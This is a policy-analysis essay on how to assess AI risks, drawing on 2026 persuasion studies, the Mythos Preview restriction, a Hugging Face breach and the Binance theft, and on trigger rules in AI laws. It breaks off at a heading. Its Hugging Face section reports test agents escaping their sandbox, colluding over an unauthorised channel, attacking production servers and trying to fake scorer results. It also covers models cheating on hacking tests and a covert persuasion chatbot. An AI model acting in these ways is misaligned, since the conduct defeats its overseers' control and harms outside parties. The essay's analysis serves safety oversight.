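Two studies from 2026 measured persuasion in very different ways. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested the ability to persuade. Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or human persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had voted on which policies to argue for and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The best could win £1,000.

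| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI that beat them | 4.1 |
| The same coached debaters, against an AI held to human speed and length | 0.0 |

The last row suggests that the AI's advantage came mostly from how much it could write. It normally sent 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When held to their pace, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Accuracy mattered less than quantity, since false claims were about as persuasive as true ones and people were very poor at noticing when a persuader made things up.

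The AI's advantage extended to behaviour. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A chat with the AI raised donations by 21p on average, compared with 7p for a chat with a professional canvasser. But when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could covertly change users' political views. They built a chatbot with the usual features and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned the voters to three groups for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone,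 whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary version, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. The covert effect on that question may have been zero, since its 95% confidence interval ran from −1.6 to 3.7 points. On a finer scale built from three questions, Velez and colleagues only just detected a covert effect, of 0.034 standard deviations compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

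The chatbot fell short even though the two models behind it could persuade people. In a separate survey experiment, they moved opinions on basic income by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations when they argued openly. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) had divided persuasion into two steps: people have to receive a message and then accept it. The covert chatbot did badly at both. It raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, although the researchers added economic news and conversation starters after seeing how rarely it came up.

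Velez and colleagues estimate that the covert argument had an effect of 0.068 standard deviations on the people who received it. Limited reach therefore explains a factor of about two (0.068 ÷ 0.034), and weaker persuasion of those it reached explains a factor of about five (0.36 ÷ 0.068). A typical covert conversation had 54 words in sentences about basic income, compared with 212 in an open one. A more forceful chatbot would probably have had a larger effect but also been easier to notice. Even the mild version led people to rate the chatbot as slightly more biased, and they were less inclined to keep using it.

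The researchers made persuasion easier in the covert test by paying people to have ten conversations a week and choosing a subject on which opinions should be easy to change. But they also made it harder by telling the chatbot to be discreet, and participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material. A company that trained a model specifically to persuade might have a larger effect.

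An analyst who started from capabilities would report roughly the 21 points, while one who started from the role of a general assistant would report roughly 1. Which figure matters depends on the chatbot's job. A charity's use of a chatbot to approach donors resembles the donation experiment, while a homework helper is closer to the covert study. Few people bring up elections unprompted. In one week in September 2026, elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite.

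An AI beat expert debaters by writing faster than they could, which requires much less than human-level ability at most cognitive tasks. An analyst who waited for AGI before studying risks would have had no reason to study persuasion.

The two studies also bear on OpenAI's decision. They show that persuasion can be measured, and cheap persuasion on a large scale may well count as new. Persuasion fits the other criteria less well, since its effects are small in ordinary use and mostly fade. But an election result stands even if voters later change their minds, and a one-point shift can decide a close race. OpenAI's choice therefore depends heavily on its definition of severity, which a reader who cares about elections may not share.

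### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of a leap in its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing to help them secure their software. In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found that the ability to exploit software flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

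A capability analyst would have asked whether the model could break into systems that most attackers cannot. Developers can test this before release, and the answer gave Anthropic a reason to act while it still controlled who had the model. Anthropic evidently considered more than the thresholds in its scaling policy. An analyst who used only those thresholds might have missed the problem, because none of them covered hacking, and Anthropic had removed even the policy's mention of cyber operations two months earlier.

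Anthropic could not have determined from capability tests who should get the model. Attackers and defenders both want a model that is good at finding and exploiting flaws, so a high score is a reason both to keep it from attackers and to give it to defenders.

A role analyst would have asked which organisations would use the model, on whose software, and with what access. The answers could have helped Anthropic choose organisations whose software many people depend on, and give them time to fix it before attackers had similar tools. The analyst would also have examined the model's work inside Anthropic, where it already acted as an autonomous agent. But without the test results, Mythos Preview would have looked like any other model awaiting release, and the analyst would have had no particular reason to think about software security.

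An analyst watching for AGI would have asked whether the model matched people across most cognitive tasks. The model would not have met a strict definition, so the analyst would have let it through. With a looser definition, the analyst might have raised an alarm but would not have known from it that software needed protecting.

In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The case shows that evidence about capability can lead a company to restrict a model. It can't show that the restriction prevented an attack, because nobody can observe what attackers would have done with unrestricted access to Mythos Preview in April.

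### The Hugging Face breach

The breach of Hugging Face in July began as a capability test. OpenAI (2026) wanted to measure its models' maximum hacking ability, so it ran them without the filters that block risky requests in its products. The agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had told them to. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

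The agents were still trying to do well on the test. METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research found that they had already worked out how to produce the expected answers without solving the problems properly. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make those answers look legitimate. The effort was pointless because OpenAI's scorer did not check for what they were trying to fake, as the company explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

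An analyst who started from capabilities would have asked how well the models could attack computer systems, which was what OpenAI was trying to find out. A high score would have been a reason to isolate the models more strictly. But a score for one agent working alone is weak evidence of what many agents can do together. METR and Redwood identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages through an unauthorised channel, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

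The score would also have left out propensity. OpenAI later built a test of how often a model attacks the surrounding infrastructure, and found that the rate can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with the ordinary ChatGPT product's instructions and software. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI's technical report called the breach a failure of alignment as much as of security. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that all five frontier models the UK AI Security Institute tested in July tried to cheat on its hacking tests, at rates of 8% to 14%. An analyst with figures like these would have treated an attack on the wrong target as a normal result of such a test.

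Taking hacking tests is also a role, and an analyst who treated it as one would have asked who was watching the agents and who could stop them. In much of its internal work, OpenAI used monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it did not use them in these tests. Responsibility was also unclear. One team had noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity, and the staff on call decided not to stop the test. The people who handled a related problem on 5 July did not know what the May observations meant. OpenAI did not know that its agents had entered Hugging Face until about a week after the breach.

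OpenAI now expects staff who receive the most serious alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An analyst who starts from deployment roles could have recommended this rule without knowing which flaws the agents would find. But that analyst would probably have missed the cooperation between agents that were supposed to work separately, and the routes out of the test environment, which nobody knew existed.

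An analysis could also easily have left out the test, because it had no customers and the main model was never meant for release. Members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, and they cited the breach as an example. But the bill requires companies to report only incidents outside structured testing, so it might not have required a report of this one.

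**Starting from general intelligence.** GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, scored below 8% on ARC-AGI-3's standard test that month. An analyst who relied on such a score would have let the hacking test go ahead. The arguments for a threshold were more useful than the threshold itself. One is that an AI can find routes nobody has listed, and an analyst who took it seriously would have asked what would happen if the isolation failed. The answer would have been useful even for a model well short of AGI.

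OpenAI had described this risk fifteen months earlier in its 2025 framework, where it warned that models able to get past its isolation or monitoring could undermine its ability to track every other risk. It also listed "long-range autonomy", which includes carrying out a cyberattack without human direction, as a topic for further research. Even so, the people running the test had fewer safeguards than customers did.

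### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 thieves stole about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea rejected the accusation. The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026) gives a timeline based on Binance's account. The attackers had gained access to employees' computers over several months, partly through a fake job interview. On 20 October they used one of those computers and an AI tool that belonged to Binance to take control of the systems of two developers who worked on its digital wallets.

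Testing whether the tool could write malicious code, or whether AI made the attackers more skilled, would have been little help here. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, security executive Ori Segal said that the victim's tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. If so, the danger came from what the tool had access to. An assistant that follows instructions well is useful to whoever gives them, including an attacker, even if tests find that it has no dangerous knowledge.

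The best question to ask beforehand was what someone could do with the tool after taking over a colleague's computer. A role analyst who compared the tool's access with each employee's job might have found that the tool offered a path from one person's computer to another's. Binance could then have limited what the tool would do for each user, or required a second person to approve sensitive actions. However, Stix and colleagues assume in their checklist that the AI system itself is misaligned or malfunctions. Binance's tool may have worked exactly as intended, so an analyst who followed the checklist too literally could have looked for the wrong kind of failure.

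A review of the tool would also have missed the months of preparation, which involved people and ordinary software. The attackers might have reached the developers' systems some other way, and it isn't clear from Binance's public account how much the tool mattered. According to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026), the company afterwards rebuilt systems and revoked the affected engineers' credentials. It would have needed to do the same after a break-in without any AI.

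Some of the most useful controls did not involve AI. During the theft, the attackers moved about 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP out of five Binance wallets in four minutes. A strict limit on hourly withdrawals could have reduced the loss, whoever was giving the orders. An analyst who looked at how fast the exchange could lose money might have proposed such a limit without examining the AI tool.

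An analyst concerned only with AGI would have had no reason to look at an office tool. The theft would not have qualified for OpenAI's list of severe risks either, since even $6.3 billion is far below "hundreds of billions". That sum is more than four times the $1.4 billion that Stix and colleagues use to separate a deviation from loss of control, although their threshold was meant for a different kind of failure. Binance says it froze about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets and would repay affected customers.

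### Why hindsight flatters every method

These comparisons make all three approaches look better than they are, because it is easy to write the right question about an internal AI tool after reading that thieves used one. Before October, an analyst at Binance would have had to consider many tools and many other ways for attackers to get in.

In its investigation, OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. But it had used what it learned from the breach to improve its monitors, including their ability to detect that type of behaviour. The claim is therefore good evidence that OpenAI could catch a repeat of the same incident, but much weaker evidence that the monitors would catch the next one, in which agents may behave differently.

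Looking back at incidents also hides false alarms. Suppose a company has 200 AI tools and a role analyst marks 40 of them as dangerous. If thieves later misuse one of the 40, the analyst can claim to have predicted it, but so could someone who had marked all 200. A fair test of the method would require the full, dated list of warnings and a record of what the company spent on the other 39. Successful defences are also hard to count. Binance says it stopped 57 suspected North Korea-linked threats in 2026, but the one that got through attracted most of the attention.

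All three cases concern computer security, and two came to light within weeks. If a profession gradually lost its skills, there would be no single date on which something went wrong. A collection of famous incidents will therefore make dependence look less important than it may be, and give an advantage to analysts who concentrate on whatever was in the news.

No past incident can test a claim about a level of AI that nobody has reached. The events of 2026 could have happened whether or not good safeguards would hold against a superintelligence. The three cases do count against waiting for such a level before starting any analysis, because serious problems occurred without it. They don't show whether the risk would change in kind if AI reached that level.

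### Risk types and starting points

The table shows what a competent analyst would probably examine from each starting point alone. "Late" means the harm could happen well before AI reached the threshold.

| Type of risk | Capabilities | Roles and dependence | General intelligence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help for beginners who want a known biological weapon | Yes | Rarely, because attackers hide their purpose | Late |
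| Attackers who use AI to hack | Yes | Partly, by finding the targets that most people depend on | Late |
| Agents that break out of a test | Partly, since ability does not show propensity | Yes, if the analyst counts a test as a role | Late, though the arguments for a threshold apply earlier |
| An organisation's own AI tool in an attacker's hands | Rarely | Yes | No |
| A weak model in a critical job | No | Yes | No |
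| Sabotage by models inside an AI company | Partly, by testing whether they could hide it | Yes | Late |
| Political persuasion | Yes, but tests can greatly overstate the effect in ordinary use | Yes, if someone measures how often persuasion reaches people | No |
| Lost skills and shared outages | No | Yes, if the review covers many organisations | No |
| Gradual disempowerment | No | Only if the review covers a whole society | Partly, if the threshold concerns replacing human work |
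| AI research that speeds itself up | Yes, though the pace is hard to measure | Partly, by showing how much of the work people still do | Yes, if the definition includes AI research |
| Harm by methods that nobody can foresee | Rarely, because tests cover known abilities | Partly, through limits that work whatever the method | Yes, but without saying what the method would be |

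## How laws choose what triggers a duty

A legislature may need years to amend a law, while an analyst can quickly add a risk that was left out. Companies have to know in the meantime whether the law applies to them, so every AI law needs a trigger, a fact that brings a duty into force. Analysts would most like to know how likely a system is to cause severe harm, but experts disagree widely about that, and a court can't wait for the harm to settle the question. Legislators therefore look for something easier to check, such as a system's purpose, the amount of computation used to train it, or its developer's income.

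Four tests help compare triggers: whether a regulator can check the trigger before any harm occurs, whether a company can avoid it without making its AI safer, whether it becomes outdated as AI improves, and whom it burdens.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems mainly by use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and attached heavy duties to a list of "high-risk" ones, including AI that screens job applicants or helps decide who receives public benefits. It placed few or no duties on most other AI. The classification depended on the system's intended purpose, as the provider described it in its instructions and sales material.

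This works well when each system has one use. A general-purpose language model can rank job applicants, write poems and answer chemistry questions, and its developer may not have designed it for any of these in particular. Under the 2021 text, a small company that built a hiring tool on such a model would have been responsible for the quality of the training data, although only the model's developer knew what the data contained. The list of uses also did not address the danger that Shevlane and colleagues later described, a model with abilities that could cause severe harm in a setting that looks harmless.

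OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, and the gap in a law based on a list of uses became hard to ignore. A year later, France, Germany and Italy still wanted to leave general-purpose models to codes of conduct. The final law, which entered into force in August 2024, kept the list of uses and added separate duties for these models. Developers whose models pose "systemic risk" must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and secure the models against theft.

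A model falls into this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Companies could dispute that comparison for months, so the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass this limit. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but must supply the evidence.

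A developer can estimate the figure in advance. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters (adjustable numbers in the model) by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text, then multiply the result by six. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, that gives 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the limit.

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, spells out what these developers should do. Signing is voluntary but gives companies an accepted way to show that they comply. The safety chapter requires signatories to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Computation thus determines who has to do an analysis, and the analysis is largely about capabilities and propensities. OpenAI stopped tracking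 persuasion under its own framework three months before the code came out, but it still has to assess manipulation for the EU because it signed the code.

### Business users as a measure of dependence

The Commission can also place a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations in the systemic-risk class, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. An annex to the Act lists the criteria the Commission should consider, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy and the tools it can use.

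Another criterion is reach, which is the closest that any of these laws comes to measuring dependence. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if its developer has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This gives the Commission a reason to put the model in the class, but doesn't put it there automatically.

The number of business users does not closely track how much they depend on a model. Suppose the forty benefits offices that share one model are in the EU, and each would need at least a month to replace it. They would count as forty business users, or 0.4% of the 10,000 that trigger the presumption. Ten thousand design studios that use a model occasionally, and could change supplier in an afternoon, would be enough to trigger it. The Commission would learn more if it also asked how long customers would need to switch, but it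 would have to rely on their guesses, and the experiments on unassisted work suggest that people overestimate how well they would manage without help.

### The high-risk rules after the delays

The list of high-risk uses triggers duties based on a system's role. It includes AI that assesses people's eligibility for essential public benefits and AI used as a safety component in electricity supply, so it would probably cover both the benefits office's system and the weak model that runs a power grid. The list doesn't account for how much depends on each system, so it treats one that serves a village the same as one that serves a whole country.

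A provider can also decide that a listed system is not high-risk because it does only a narrow procedural task or preparatory work for a human decision. The provider has to document this judgement, and the exemption never applies to systems that profile people. But "preparatory" can be interpreted broadly. If staff approve 98% of an AI's recommendations after a glance, the AI is making most of the decisions, even if the provider has documented its role as preparatory.

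Most of the duties for listed uses were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, mainly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. In May 2026 the Parliament and the member states agreed on fixed start dates of 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems in use before the duties start will mostly be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030.

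The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine those models' developers since August 2026. Legislators added these duties to the Act last, but they took effect before most of the high-risk rules, which were designed first. Until December 2027, a European benefits office can let an AI system make 800 decisions a day without the Act's high-risk safeguards. Even after that, the Act won't require the office to test whether its staff can cope with the system switched off for a day.

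### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, became law in September 2025. It follows the principle of "trust but verify" from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Companies design and publish their own safety practices, and the state checks their claims. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, explains this approach as a response to limited evidence, which means that a government may lock in bad rules if it acts early or leave people exposed if it waits. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence for better laws later.

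The law applies to frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which must also have more than $500 million in yearly revenue (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Legislators had narrowed the bill to win over opponents. According to the California State Assembly's privacy committee, they raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, dropped independent audits due to begin in 2030, and removed a provision letting the Attorney General adjust a definition by regulation.

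The revenue limit exempts small companies, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. Whatever it built, a laboratory that was funded by investors and sold nothing would be exempt from most of the law.

Large developers have to explain how they assess "catastrophic risk", which Shen and Lim describe in *Landmark laws for AI transparency* as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight.

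The $1 billion financial limit is less than a hundredth of OpenAI's, which starts at hundreds of billions of dollars, but the list of incident types keeps the definition narrow. The Binance theft cost about six times the limit, but people planned and directed it, so it probably wouldn't count even if the exchange's AI tool ran on a frontier model. The blackout caused by a weak model wouldn't count because the model is too small. Gradual disempowerment involves no single incident that could count.

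SB 53 goes further than many AI laws in covering what companies do with models they haven't released. Large developers must assess catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models and send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months. The EU Act mainly covers models that companies put on the market, and lawyers dispute how far it applies to models kept in-house. The main model in the Hugging Face breach was never meant for release, so a law triggered only by sales would not have covered the use that caused the damage.

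Singer and colleagues identify several hard choices that California still faces in putting the law into practice, including which companies to cover, how detailed their safety frameworks should be, and how to sort incident reports by urgency. A framework that requires only "appropriate testing" is too vague to check, but one that names every test may be out of date within a year, as Anthropic found with its own quick biology tests. Incident reports raise a similar problem, because if a company sends the state every odd log entry, officials could miss the important one.

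Singer and colleagues also want California to strengthen the organisations that test and assess models, ensure that the government hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The first seems the most urgent, because verification means little if nobody outside the companies can do it. California would need access like METR's at Anthropic, but to several companies at once. One of the report's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic, so what California decides now affects their own work.

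The approach is spreading. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar laws or bills in New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts, and finds an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* argues that SB 53 already works as a national standard, because most big companies operate in California and are unlikely to keep separate safety practices for each state.

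### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a very different bill, S. 5493, in September 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently, pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and then require the department's approval before a company could deploy an advanced system. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill has not become law.

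*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence in two ways, according to the summary Sanders and Casar published on 3 September. The first definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The second covers systems whose capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level.

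The ban would cover AGI as well as superintelligence, because a system that only matches people is AGI by most definitions and falls well short of Bostrom's superintelligence. It might even cover some systems below AGI, because a broad range of tasks need not be most tasks. The definition also doesn't specify which humans the system has to match, and that choice could decide whether a model is legal.

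Press accounts from the day the bill was introduced used a higher bar, a difference of one verb that could matter just as much. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) described a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", and Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) used similar words.

The bill's other trigger may matter more in practice. The bill also bans any system that displays a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The text lists six, and any one is enough to trigger the ban. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), the first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is hacking into computers by getting around restrictions. Roll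 Call names three more: deceiving humans, modifying the system's own functions, and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

These traits are capabilities, and existing models probably have several of them. GPT-6 Astra clearly has the hacking trait, and far weaker models can write a convincing lie. Reason points out that the sponsors themselves said in September that current models can hack into computers and automate research. If that is right, the ban would apply to systems that millions of people already use. It covers anyone who develops, possesses, funds or deploys such a system, inside or outside a company.

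Reason's objection that the bill punishes what a system could do instead of harm it has done is weak by itself. Governments ban private possession of nuclear weapons whether or not the weapons have caused harm, and the bill's sponsors compare its penalties to those for building such weapons illegally. Reason's complaints about the drafting are stronger. The bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it, and its criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Unlike a bomb's designers, who know what they are building, an AI developer may discover only after training that a model can deceive people, and by then it already possesses the model.

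The bill could also discourage companies from testing for the traits it covers. In November, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Under this bill, that declaration could become evidence in a criminal case. A sensible company would then run fewer tests, keep vaguer records, and stop inviting outside evaluators such as METR. Legislators could reduce the problem by protecting developers who promptly report a trait and isolate the model, and by punishing those who hide a trait.

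Supporters of the bill think voluntary restraint has failed. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement from Sanders's Senate office, says that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to stop or pause if their technology outpaced their safeguards. It accuses them of racing ahead anyway and cites the agents that conspired at OpenAI. Casar told reporters that no other industry regulates itself by its own tolerance for risk, and that the bill would not pause all AI. Some people in the industry agree. Cappelletti quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, as saying that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

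Other critics share the worry but do not support the ban. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, thinks a permanent ban by one country goes too far, though he could accept a pause of several years and wants a federal AI agency. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but declined to endorse the ban, calling for a "more measured approach".

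Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" that would deal only with recursive self-improvement. This is a better target, for the reasons Narayanan gives, but the bill would need the definition that the first one lacks. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) offers a possible starting point. It proposes stronger safeguards and limits as research becomes more autonomous, but would let people keep using AI in research they direct. A regulator could examine who chooses the experiments and who approves the next training run, much as a role analyst would. Microsoft also proposes that governments be required to test the most advanced models before release. The company sells computing power and AI products, so it has an interest in rules its customers can accept, but these rules would burden its own industry too.

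### A limit on military roles

The EU AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, although targeting is among the most dangerous roles an AI could have.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Afterwards the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reports in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. China's account was broader and even less specific. It said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

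The reported agreement limits a role. It would apply to weak and strong models alike, and neither country would have to reveal what its models can do, so it is easier to agree on than a limit on capability. But "involved" is vague. An officer who has to approve 200 targets an hour has 18 seconds for each, and an officer who approves a whole campaign in the morning is arguably involved in every strike that follows. By contrast, the White House put in writing in November 2024 that Presidents Biden and Xi had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement specified the decision it covered, though neither it nor the reported agreement came with inspections.

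### The four tests

| Trigger | Can a regulator check it before harm? | Can a company avoid it without making AI safer? | Does it age? | Whom does it burden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed high-risk use (EU) | Yes, if the provider describes the use honestly | Yes, by calling the task preparatory | Slowly, as new uses appear | Providers and users, including small ones |
| Training computation (EU, California) | Yes, even before training | Yes, by staying just below the limit or adding ability later | Quickly | The few developers with the most computing power |
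| 10,000 business users (EU) | Yes, once there are customers | Perhaps, by selling through intermediaries | Slowly | Developers of popular models |
| $500 million in revenue (California) | Yes, from the accounts | Perhaps, by restructuring | Slowly, with inflation | Established companies, but not rich newcomers without sales |
| Precursor traits (proposed ban) | Only with good tests | Yes, by testing less | Existing models may already have them | Anyone who builds, holds, funds or deploys such a system |
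| Matching human performance (proposed ban) | Poorly, without an agreed test and comparison group | Yes, by disputing the test | Little, if the comparison group stays fixed | The same people |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Hardly, without inspections | Yes, by approving everything | Slowly, though faster warfare adds pressure | Armed forces |

Training computation does best on the first test and worst on the third. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that a fixed limit becomes a less accurate measure of capability over time, and says that algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, developers could match a model that took 10^26 operations with 10^25 after about four and a half years. At the threefold yearly gain in Anthropic's example of normal progress, they would need about two years. The new model would be just as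 capable but would fall below California's limit by a factor of ten. The limit would still cover older, less efficient models that no longer raised concern.

The EU Commission can change its threshold without a new law. In California, the Department of Technology recommends changes each year, but the legislature has to pass them. Changing a threshold will not fix the problem that a model can become more capable after training. For example, a better harness greatly raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 without further training.

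The EU's underlying definition, by contrast, loosens as the field advances because it compares a model with the most advanced ones, as does Moonshot's standard for hacking skills. A model that could help a beginner make a weapon might therefore count as high-impact one year and not the next. A fixed baseline like Anthropic's would avoid this.

Companies may also organise themselves around a limit. Brookings reports concern that the sudden jump in obligations at SB 53's thresholds could tempt developers to stay just below 10^26 operations or arrange their business to keep revenue under $500 million. The temptation depends on the consequences of crossing a threshold. Most companies won't redesign a model to avoid publishing a safety framework, but they will try very hard to avoid a risk of 20 years in prison, including by disputing how the law defines the threshold.

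A crude trigger is much more acceptable for a light duty than for a heavy one. A regulator can reasonably use computation to decide who must test a model and report the results, since a mistake means some paperwork for a harmless developer. Before it stops a model's release or prosecutes anyone, it should have evidence about what the model can do or what it is used for. The EU's presumption works roughly like this, because a developer can contest it. Microsoft proposes something similar for dangers that nobody has defined yet. Legislation passed in advance would let governments first demand information and tests, then require safeguards, and only then restrict a developer's computing power.

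Neither arrangement would help with a weak model used for a critical job. A regulator who starts with computation will never ask that model's developer for a test, so the list of uses has to cover it, and in the EU that list will not apply for another year.

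## How to combine the three kinds of evidence in one estimate

The EU can cover powerful models with one set of rules and AI in critical jobs with another. But an organisation deciding whether to use a particular system needs a single answer, so it has to combine what it knows about the system's role, abilities and tendencies.

### The procedure

The analyst first lists every role the system has, including tests and internal use. For each role, the list gives the number of tasks a year, the system's access and permissions, and the people who depend on the results. The analyst needs this information to turn the other evidence into an estimate. For example, if a system has a 1% tendency to delete files, the analyst can't estimate the risk without knowing how many files it handles and whether it has permission to delete them.

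The analyst then names the harmful acts that are possible in each role and estimates how often each would succeed:

incidents per year = tasks per year × chance of a harmful act per task × chance that the safeguards miss it

The analyst can take the number of tasks from contracts and logs, and the chance of a harmful act from propensity tests, provided the tests resemble the role. OpenAI found that its model's rate of attacks on surrounding systems could fall more than 100-fold in the ordinary ChatGPT setup, so a rate from one role can be badly wrong for another. The analyst can rule out any act that good capability tests show the system can't perform. For acts it can perform, its abilities also affect how likely it is to get past the safeguards.

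For misuse, the middle number is the chance that someone asks for harmful help and the model gives it. Outages don't fit the formula, because the harm comes from the system doing nothing. They need a separate line and their own unit, such as delayed decisions. The analyst should also record how bad each incident would be, since ten misdirected letters may matter less than one missed emergency payment.

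In the last step, the analyst accounts for the model's general ability by marking every safeguard that works only while the model is less able than its overseers, then repeating the calculation on the assumption that all of those safeguards fail together.

### A worked example

Suppose five benefits offices share one AI system. Each uses it for 800 decisions a day on 250 days a year, which makes a million decisions a year. The harmful act is closing a valid claim and altering the record to hide the mistake. The probabilities here are invented. The system does this once in a million decisions. An automatic monitor misses 20% of cases, and staff who check decisions separately miss half of those, so the safeguards together miss 10% (0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1). The offices can expect 1,000,000 × 0.000001 × 0.1 = 0.1 undetected incidents a year, or one every ten years.

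That figure would rise to one a year if the system spread to fifty offices, or if the five offices installed a new model that could defeat both safeguards.

| Case | Decisions a year | Harmful acts | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five offices | 1 million | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Fifty offices | 10 million | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Five offices, model that defeats the safeguards | 1 million | 1 | 0 | 1 |

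Reporting only the last column would make the two changes look like the same problem. With fifty offices, the safeguards still work. Improving them until they miss 1% of cases instead of 10% would bring the figure back to 0.1. Staff could learn what goes wrong from the cases they catch, about nine a year. The regulator might accept the increase, because each claimant's risk is the same as before and the system serves ten times as many people.

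With the new model, a slightly better monitor probably wouldn't help, and staff would have no caught cases to study. The offices should go back to the old model or remove the new one's permission to close claims and edit records. They could also add limits that don't depend on being smarter than the model, such as a cap on closed claims, set where the model can't change it.

### When safeguards fail together

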